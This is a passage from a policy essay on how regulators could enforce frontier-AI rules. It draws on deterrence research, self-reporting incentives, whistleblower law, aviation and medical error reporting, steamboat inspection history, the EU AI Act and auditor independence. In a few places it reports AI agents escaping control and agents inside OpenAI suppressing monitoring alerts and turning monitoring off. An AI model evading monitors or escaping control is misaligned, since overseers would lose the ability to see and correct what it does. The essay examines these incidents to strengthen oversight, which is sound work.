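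Cimino similarly argued that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz replied that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

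Whether officials should wait for a judge before suspending a model depends heavily on how long the judge takes. Suppose a suspension costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. Each day of waiting is worse than a day of suspension if the chance of disaster is above 0.5% a day, because 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million. Nobody can measure that chance accurately, and an official with a grudge could exaggerate it. A judge can act within hours, and under American workplace safety law can restrain an imminent danger for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. A sensible compromise would let the Commerce Department suspend a model for a few days by itself and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

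Giving the power to only one department, as the FRONTIER Act does, is also risky because that department might be too friendly to the companies. State courts could provide a second route, and eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for orders against its further testing of advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Calvin feared that Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending a model even to prevent a catastrophe. Cimino said the company would revise the sections that override state law. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

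Whoever holds the power also needs to know when to use it, and Anthropic's draft relies on outside evaluators for this. They would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The draft would only require evaluators to register with the department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to be licensed, much as Ball proposed for private regulators. Bullock thought that without licensing, evaluators would compete by lowering their standards.

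### When there is no time to escalate

The first condition for the pyramid is that the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly. Frontier developers meet it better than most businesses, because there are only a few of them and they release new models several times a year. But a developer that is running out of money, or thinks the next model will determine who wins the market, may care little about how a regulator will treat it next year. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion fails against a company that cares only about profit and expects to deal with the regulator only once.

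Officials who meet the same companies every month may grow too close to them. Braithwaite proposed bringing in outsiders. In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, he argues that money will corrupt a regulator that deals only with business. For AI, the outsiders might include safety groups with the right to see incident reports and object when officials do nothing.

The regulator must also be able to tell an honest mistake from a cover-up, and a model that is safe to use again from one that only looks safe. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a critique of the theory, points out that the approach demands considerable competence from inspectors. An agency with only a few AI specialists might misjudge both, and would then be lenient with the wrong companies.

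Escalation may take too long. If each of the first three steps took two months, a regulator would need half a year to reach a suspension, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. A single catastrophic breach is a worse problem. In the repeated game, a developer that evades the rules for one year does limited damage, and the regulator can respond the next year. But if one evasion lets a model help someone release a dangerous virus, no later response can undo the harm.

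Supporters of escalation reply that the regulator doesn't have to start with the mildest measure. When the Law Commission was considering whether civil sanctions should come before prosecution, the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator, objected to a rigid sequence. It wanted to be able to prosecute straight away when the harm was serious and milder measures were unlikely to work. An AI regulator could similarly start with advice for a late form about a minor fault, a fine for failing to report the theft of a model's weights, or a suspension for an uncontrolled escape.

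This is a good reply, but it requires the regulator to recognise a serious risk before the harm happens. Legislators can help by listing in advance the events that justify skipping steps, so that officials don't have to argue about it during an emergency. The regulator can also learn about a developer's management from the lower steps. If a developer has twice reported minor incidents late, officials should be quicker to suspend its next model when they see signs of danger.

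## Do penalties make companies safer, or make them hide failures?

A regulator that starts with advice and escalates to punishment learns about many problems from companies' own reports. If the threat of punishment makes companies report less, they may look safer while the danger stays the same. Most research on deterrence is about factories and ordinary crime, and most research on open reporting is about aircraft and hospitals, so neither was designed for AI developers.

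### Penalties alone and in combination

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime, sorted into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policies significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations reduced it consistently. The paper recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, as part of a mix of measures much like Braithwaite's pyramid.

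*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), gives an idea of how small the effects were. For companies facing several kinds of sanction, the average correlation between sanctions and compliance was 0.114, so sanctions accounted for only about 1% of the variation. For punitive sanctions alone, the average was 0.083 in studies that compared companies at a single time. In the two studies that followed companies over time, it was −0.053, or slightly more offending. Neither of the punitive figures was statistically distinguishable from zero.

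These results don't show that punishment fails. Regulators punish companies that break rules, so punished companies can look worse than others even if the punishment improved them. But the more rigorous studies in the 2014 review tended to find less deterrence, so better methods might not produce stronger evidence for penalties. "Corporate crime" also covers everything from price-fixing to missing safety signs. Several members of the team later argued that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence rating of "low".

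### What inspections achieve

Random inspections give better evidence, because the inspected firms are not chosen for already being in trouble. Levine's testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), describes a study he ran with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar firms. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or cut jobs.

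The researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its firms. For that reason, a U.S. Department of Labor review of the study rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. The study also can't separate the effect of the fine from that of the advice, because an inspector who fines a firm for a missing machine guard also tells the manager that the guard is missing.

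*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), by the same three researchers, studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a 9% fall. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by only 3%, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the work. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time.

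Inspections seem to work better when a penalty can follow. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, describes a review of studies from 1990 to 2013. The review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. In 2005, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward reached a similar conclusion about American pulp and paper mills. When a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year, while inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect.

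The Californian firms had 34 employees on average, and many could probably learn something from an inspector. A frontier developer knows more about its models than any inspector does, so it would learn less from a visit, and more of any improvement in safety would have to come from the possibility of a penalty.

### Publicity

Publicising a penalty costs a regulator almost nothing. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment, since factories just above and just below it are probably similar, but local newspapers are more likely to hear about the ones above.

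The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that after a press release, violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles fell by 73%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. His 2017 draft conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

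The improvement happened only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, so employers fixed their workplaces to avoid those demands. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they have similar leverage because they are hard to replace and a rival would often hire them.

Frontier developers already follow each other closely, and a serious accident at one of them is international news within hours, so a press release about it would tell the others very little. A press release would be more useful for a breach that outsiders can't see, such as a skipped test, because that might surprise the company's own staff.

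### Certainty and severity

Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows the familiar claim that certainty deters more than severity, arguing that the certainty of getting caught matters most. California's "three strikes" law shows that even a very severe penalty can have a modest effect. Under the original law, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced at least 25 years in prison for any further felony. In 2007, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of only one. They estimated that the threat of the longer sentence reduced arrests by 17% to 20%.

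Many offenders don't know what sentence they face, or they act while angry or drunk. They may also care much less about their twentieth year in prison than about their first. A company with a legal department has fewer of these problems, but its managers may still care less about a penalty that is years away. An executive who expects a $2 million bonus this year for releasing a model may not worry about a fine the company will pay seven years later, after its last appeal, when somebody else is in charge. Quick penalties could therefore deter managers more than larger ones that come late.

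Nagin's conclusion also depends on getting caught leading to something unpleasant, though not necessarily draconian, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of his work. The research therefore supports spending more on detection once a penalty is large enough to matter, but not combining excellent monitoring with a fine that a frontier developer earns back in minutes.

### The day-care fine

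The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire is an experiment in Israeli day-care centres, where a small fine led parents to collect their children late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini ran it in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After the first four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee for day care was about $380.

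The six centres that introduced a fine each averaged 8 late collections a week before it, about 16 while it applied, and almost 19 after they dropped it. The four centres that never charged a fine stayed between 8 and 10 throughout.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain the result mainly by what parents learned from the fine, rather than by guilt. The contract specified no consequence for coming late, so parents may have worried that the manager would eventually exclude their child. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. That would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents could not forget what they had learned.

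Companies could draw the same conclusion. If managers at a frontier developer hold back from a risky release because they fear an unpredictable public and political reaction, a law that caps fines at $1 million might reassure them.

The day-care result is less likely to carry over when a fine is large. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. It should also matter whether the fine is the worst that can happen, and a developer that breaks SB 53 still has to worry about other laws, negligence claims and court orders. The day-care fine was also a private charge, not a punishment for breaking the law. The Swiss cantons' fine for not voting was tiny too, but it came with a legal duty, and people voted more while the duty lasted.

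Ten centres in one city are also limited evidence for a general rule. In later survey experiments, people asked to imagine the same situation said a fine would make them more punctual.

### Protected reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

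The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a national system for reporting errors. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares them. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

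A pilot who reports an error within ten days also gets some protection if the FAA learns about it from another source. The agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the error was inadvertent and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots, controllers and others now send about 100,000 reports a year.

Denmark provides better evidence that protection increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that promised confidentiality and protected anyone who reported within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or drug or alcohol abuse. Reports rose to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also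 made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, incident reports from air traffic controllers fell by about half after a prosecution, according to Bert Ruitenberg, a controller who wrote about the case. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff in Amsterdam because a tow truck was pulling another aircraft across the runway. Prosecutors later charged the controllers, although nobody had been hurt.

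More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have also improved greatly, and nobody has isolated the effect of protected reporting. Still, an airline is unlikely to fix a confusing runway approach that no pilot has reported.

### Prosecutions for medical error

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a 75-year-old patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught told her colleagues about the mistake straight away. The rules required the hospital to report the drug error to the state, but it did not, and federal inspectors learned about the error from an anonymous tip the following year. Prosecutors never charged the hospital, but in 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced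 her to three years' probation.

The case led to punishment for the person who had been candid, but not for the organisation, which hadn't been. Nursing organisations warned that nurses would stop reporting errors. That is plausible, but there seem to be no good measurements of whether they did. Kentucky passed a law in 2024 that protects health workers from prosecution for most errors, so comparing it with Tennessee might eventually show whether the threat of prosecution reduces reporting.

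British evidence is mixed. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of manslaughter by gross negligence after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. Many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used her written reflections on her mistakes, and said they would write less in their own. The organisation that defended her said the jury had never seen those notes, but the fear spread anyway. Yet the number of safety incidents that English hospitals reported nationally kept rising over the next few years, to around two million a year. Most of those incidents caused no harm, so the total is weak evidence of whether doctors became less willing to report their worst mistakes.

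Prosecuting people for concealing failures may make others more likely to report them. In 1999 a nurse at Hiroo Hospital in Tokyo accidentally injected a patient with disinfectant, and the patient died. Japanese law required doctors to report unnatural deaths to the police within 24 hours, and a court convicted the hospital's director over the failure to report this one. Reports of medical accidents to the police rose several-fold over the next five years, although other hospital scandals in 1999 probably contributed.

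In the United States, OSHA requires companies to keep a log of injuries, and in the late 1980s it imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor records. Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large plants then more than doubled, probably because the plants were recording more of their injuries. Large penalties can therefore make companies more candid if they punish hiding a failure rather than the failure itself.

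### A lower penalty for companies that report themselves

A state may want to penalize companies that break the rules and also get them to admit it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a state can reduce the penalty for companies that report themselves without weakening deterrence.

Suppose a developer that hides a breach has a one-in-five chance of paying a $20 million penalty, so its expected penalty is $4 million. If the state charges $3.9 million to any developer that reports its own breach, reporting is slightly cheaper than hiding, and a developer that cares only about money will report. The discount hardly encourages breaches, because it changes the decision to break the rule only when the breach would earn the developer between $3.9 million and $4 million.

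If r is the penalty for a company that reports itself, S is the penalty for a hidden breach and p is the chance of paying it, the state should set r just low enough that

r < p × S

The state saves money because it no longer has to find the developers that report. Developers that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a $20 million penalty.

The discount has to be about the right size. If the fine for a self-reported breach were only $500,000, a developer would profit from any breach worth more than that, but if it were $10 million, the developer would hide the breach. The state also has to catch enough hidden breaches. If it caught only one in 50, the expected penalty for hiding a breach would be $400,000, and the fine for reporting one would have to be even lower.

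Experience with pollution supports this. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to use the scheme if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

In the simple example, the company knows about its own breach, but a real company may not. The law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company searching for wrongdoing also creates evidence against itself, so heavy liability can discourage it from searching. For example, a developer might avoid checking whether its agents have escaped, and so have no escapes to report. The state can reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their agents and penalising those that don't, even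 if nothing goes wrong.

A report can also help victims sue. Suppose they would win $5 million from the developer if they learned about the breach. Hiding it now costs an average of $5 million, which is one-fifth of the $25 million in combined penalty and damages. Reporting it also costs $5 million in damages, so the developer gains nothing by reporting even if the state waives its whole penalty. If the state doubles the penalty for a hidden breach to $40 million, hiding costs $9 million on average. The state can then charge a developer that reports almost $4 million on top of the damages, and reporting is still cheaper.

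### Confidential reports and whistleblowers in state AI laws

SB 53 gets part of this right by penalizing developers that fail to report serious incidents. A developer that reports on time owes no penalty under SB 53 for the incident itself, unless it also broke its own safety framework or another duty. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, which may not outweigh the lawsuits that a report could bring.

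Developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public, including journalists and competitors, cannot get them through the state's public records law. This protection is much weaker than the one pilots have, because the office can pass a report to other state agencies and SB 53 does not stop the Attorney General, the official most likely to sue, from using it in court.

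Whistleblowers can raise the chance that the state discovers a hidden breach. If they raised it from one in five to one in two, the expected cost of hiding a breach that carries a $20 million penalty would rise from $4 million to $10 million.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the Attorney General, federal officials or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who sues need only show that the warning contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on how the company is responding.

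These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. New York's RAISE Act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's labour law, which also covers former employees and contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

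Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that employees or outsiders revealed. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

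SB 53 offers no such reward, and a share of its penalties would be too small to matter. Even 30% of a $1 million penalty is only $300,000, while a senior researcher at a frontier developer may own shares worth many millions. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten to cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists revealed them.

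A company and its employees may also want different things from leniency. Angelucci and Han note that leniency schemes for companies that report themselves often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report are rare. A legislature could offer leniency only to whoever reported first, whether a company or an employee. A manager who planned to hide a failed test would then have to worry that the engineer who ran it would report it first.

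### When a company's disclosures become evidence

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that candour can be risky for a frontier developer. The state is using the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI made the admission to an office that was already investigating it, and prosecutors in every field use what companies tell them during an investigation.

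The state also relies on OpenAI's publications. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites the company's disclosure in October that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. It also cites a research report that OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers need to know about that finding, but a company lawyer who has read the complaint might advise researchers not to publish the next one.

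The state can reasonably reply that it could hardly prove OpenAI misled the public without the company's own account of what it knew. It also complains that OpenAI has not been open enough for the full extent of the problem to be known. If every disclosure gave a company immunity, it could escape liability for any accident by publishing a frank report afterwards.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that, even before the lawsuit, AI companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency when unsure whether an incident was significant. If the company publishes less after November, the lawsuit may be one reason, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has become more cautious about disclosing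 incidents or has had fewer of them.

One compromise, borrowed from aviation, would bar the state from using a promptly filed incident report as evidence but let it sue over the same facts if it learned them another way. This works for pilots because radar recordings and controllers provide independent evidence. At a frontier developer, nearly all the evidence is in the company's own logs, so protecting the report could give the company almost complete immunity unless inspectors or auditors can read those logs. The protection should end if the company lied in the report or left out something important.

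### A small number of very rich developers

NASA can make a pilot's report anonymous because it receives so many. If one of six AI developers reported an escaped agent, experts could probably guess which company it was even after the regulator removed its name. A whistleblower from a team of ten would be just as easy to identify. Confidentiality for AI developers therefore has to come from legal limits on how officials use reports.

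The small number of developers makes detection much easier. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year, so they rely on chance and reputation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants permanently. Placing 20 inspectors at each of ten frontier developers, at $500,000 a year per inspector, would cost a government $100 million a year, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for a single day. It would be harder to find 200 people who understood the models than to fund their salaries.

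Measuring whether any of this worked would also be harder. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9% fall, but nobody can measure a fall in catastrophes that have never happened. Officials would have to count smaller failures, many of which only the developer can see. Suppose a developer has 100 such failures one year and reports 40, then has 80 the next year and reports 72. It has become safer and more honest, but its reported failures have risen by 80%, so a regulator that based penalties on the number of reports would punish it for improving.

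## What consent and oversight requirements make enforceable

A rule is easier to enforce if obeying it leaves something officials can check, such as a signature or a certificate. A court would have to decide what "respect" meant if a law told researchers to respect the people they study, but if the law required each person's signed agreement, an official would only have to ask for the form, and anyone who never signed one would have a specific complaint. The Human Tissue Act 2004 made breaches easier to identify in a similar way.

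An oversight requirement makes problems more likely to be found, because somebody has the job of looking for them. It also creates offences that are simple to prove, such as operating without a licence.

### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had the disease. The researchers told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood" and kept them from receiving penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. Doctors knew about the study because the researchers published papers on it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and recommended continuing it. The study ended only in 1972, after Buxtun gave documents to a journalist and the Associated Press published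 the story.

The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study had little chance to complain about it because nobody had honestly described it to them. In 1974 the US government agreed to pay about $10 million to settle a lawsuit by survivors and families, but prosecutors never charged anyone.

Congress passed the National Research Act the same year, requiring any institution that wanted federal money for health research on people to set up a review board to approve the studies. Under the federal regulations, a board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist. Researchers must normally get each participant's informed consent on a signed form, which the board checks before it is used. More than a dozen other federal agencies adopted the same rules in 1991.

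The main sanction is the loss of federal funding. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal officials found that the consent form had called the chemical a medication and had not explained that its use was experimental. In July they suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people. Johns Hopkins received more federal medical research money than any other American university, so the suspension was a much bigger threat than most fines. But it also affected researchers and patients who had nothing to do with the asthma study, and officials let some of the work resume within days.

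Researchers at American universities now routinely get approval and signed consent before they begin, which British pathologists did not do under the Human Tissue Act 1961. Congress achieved this without threatening anyone with prison, partly because universities badly wanted federal research funding. However, nobody has measured how much harm review boards prevent, and Tuskegee would have made researchers more careful even without a new law.

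### Privately funded research

Threatening to withhold federal research money puts little pressure on a company that doesn't want it. The Food and Drug Administration separately requires consent and review for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, but a lot of other private research falls outside both sets of rules.

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users, without asking them first, to test whether emotions spread from one person to another. Researchers at Cornell University helped with the study, but Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on human-subjects research. A frontier developer that tested whether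 its chatbot could change users' political opinions might also have no duty to follow those rules.

A legislature can close this gap by applying the duty to everyone. Since 2002 Maryland has required all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it.

### How steamboat inspection failed and then improved

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress responded in July with *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. Its penalties were severe for the time. An owner who ran a boat without a licence owed $500, half of which went to the informer, and a crew member whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for ten years. If a boiler burst and a victim sued, the court presumed that the owner or crew had been negligent.

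Owners also had to get their boilers inspected every six months. A judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner paid each of them $5 per inspection, and the Act did not define a sound boiler. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the inspections as often "perfunctory when not fraudulent". Even an honest inspector learned very little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. If a boat failed inspection, officials had almost no way to stop it, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

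Congress rewrote the system in August 1852. Owners still paid for inspections, but the money went to the Treasury, which paid the inspectors fixed salaries. An inspector who took any other payment lost his job and could go to prison for up to six months. Signing a false certificate carried the same maximum sentence. Every year the inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers by filling them with water at about one and a half times the working pressure. An owner whose boat failed inspection could not try another set of inspectors until he had fixed the faults.

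Engineers and pilots now needed licences too. Working without one, or hiring someone who had none, carried a $100 penalty. Engineers and pilots had to point out defects to the inspectors or lose their licences, so an engineer who kept quiet to please the owner risked his career.

The annual figures that Langlois and colleagues collected for the western rivers give these averages, counting both passengers and crew:

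| Period | Boiler explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from them per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 22.6 | 250 |
| 1839–43 | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |

Travel had already been getting safer since the 1820s as boilers improved, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act beyond that trend, but a marked effect of the 1852 Act. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have expected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but there were 2.2. By 1860 the expected rate had fallen to 3.7 and the actual rate was 2.2, so the Act may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Better pumps, which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, also spread shortly before 1852 and probably explain some of the drop.

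The Act did less about other dangers. In the eight years after it passed, total steamboat deaths were still 65% of the earlier figure, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018). Scientific American published an inspector's count for 1860 that attributed 80 of that year's 474 deaths to explosions and 308 to collisions, mostly the one that sank the *Lady Elgin*.

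The worst explosion under the 1852 Act came in April 1865, when the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Probably more than 1,700 died. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the captain had been in a hurry and had accepted a quick patch to a damaged boiler. Inspectors had certified the *Sultana* for only 376 passengers, but their certificate could not stop a captain from overloading the boat or neglecting its boilers afterwards.

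In 1871 Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* on steam vessels. The act put one official in charge of inspectors nationwide and let a board of senior inspectors write rules with the force of law, if the Treasury secretary approved them. Inspections now covered ferries, tugs and freight boats, and captains needed licences. An inspector whose misconduct led to a death could be guilty of manslaughter. Boats had to carry a gauge that recorded every time the steam pressure exceeded the limit, and the inspectors locked it away from the crew.

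*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) concludes from this history that AI needs detailed rules and a central expert regulator, and that the rules should cover how people use a technology as well as how companies build it. The *Sultana* disaster supports covering use. The case for centralisation is weaker, because explosions had already fallen sharply under the local inspectors of 1852. The Waterways Journal reports that the risk fell over about 30 years from one death per 55,174 people carried to one per 1.7 million, but better ships must also have contributed.

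Central control did not guarantee good inspections either. In June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. An inspector had passed the ship about six weeks earlier, although many of its life preservers were rotten. After the fire, President Roosevelt ordered an investigation of the inspection service.

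### Consent and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a consent requirement much like the one in medical research. It applies when a company tests certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Before testing software that ranks job applicants, for example, a company must explain the test to the applicants, including how long it will last and how they can ask for the software's decision to be reversed, and get their consent. It must date and document the consent and give each applicant a copy. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

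The company also needs approval from a national authority, which can suspend or end the test. An applicant who discovers that the company tested the software on them without asking can complain to that authority, and the missing consent form is good evidence. They don't have to prove that the software was biased or that it was the reason they didn't get the job. Police can sometimes test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible.

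Under the EU AI Act's "human oversight" duty, companies must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. That person usually works for the organisation that uses the AI, so the duty differs from a requirement for outside oversight. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duty from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for many systems.

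Parts of the oversight requirement would be easy to enforce. An inspector can test whether a stop button works. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, and a record can show whether they did. It is much harder to show that an overseer really thought about a decision. But if a log shows that a bank employee approved 400 of a system's credit decisions in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, the bank will struggle to argue that anyone was overseeing them.

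### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Frontier developers in Illinois will need an outside audit every year from 2028, and a proposed amendment to New York's RAISE Act would require one there too. The Illinois Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that skips the audit. A skipped audit should be easy to prove because officials will know that no report has arrived, but a lenient one is much harder to detect.

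The developer hires its own auditor, as do the companies that signed the White House Accord. Steamboat owners in 1838, by contrast, had to accept an inspector appointed by a judge. According to the National Law Review, the Illinois Act requires the auditor to have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial conflicts. If the ban on conflicts covers only owning shares in the developer or consulting for it, the biggest conflict remains, because the developer pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it.

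Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a critical report would end the contract, reporting a problem honestly would cost the auditor $10 million. A 5% chance of a $20 million penalty for a false report costs only $1 million on average, so an auditor that cares only about money will approve the developer.

American review boards have a similar problem, because companies can pay a commercial board to review their studies. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, revealed that it had invented a company and a risky surgical gel and sent the same fake study to three such boards. Two rejected it, but the third gave it the one approval a real company would have needed.

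The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat in India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and re-measured some of the pollution themselves. Later, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most.

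Illinois could copy this by collecting the fees itself, assigning the auditors and re-testing a few of their results. It could also copy the 1852 rule that stopped an owner from trying other inspectors before fixing the faults. The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) argued that no American agency was well placed to audit AI, and that trusting outside auditors to be independent and accurate is notoriously difficult. If only three firms can do the work and all hope to sell other services to developers, assigning them at random won't make them independent.

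### What the auditor may see

An honest auditor can still miss a breach if the developer controls what the auditor sees. At Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose test environment leaked twice in rehearsals, an auditor who read only the safety framework would find a sensible rule requiring a sealed environment. An auditor who also read the rehearsal logs and interviewed the head of safety would learn that the environment had leaked and that the vice-president had known.

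The auditor may need to examine the model too. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only type in questions and read the answers will miss problems. With access to the model's weights, an auditor can study its internal workings or retrain it to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Developers reasonably worry that more access makes theft more likely, but auditors can work on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the model.

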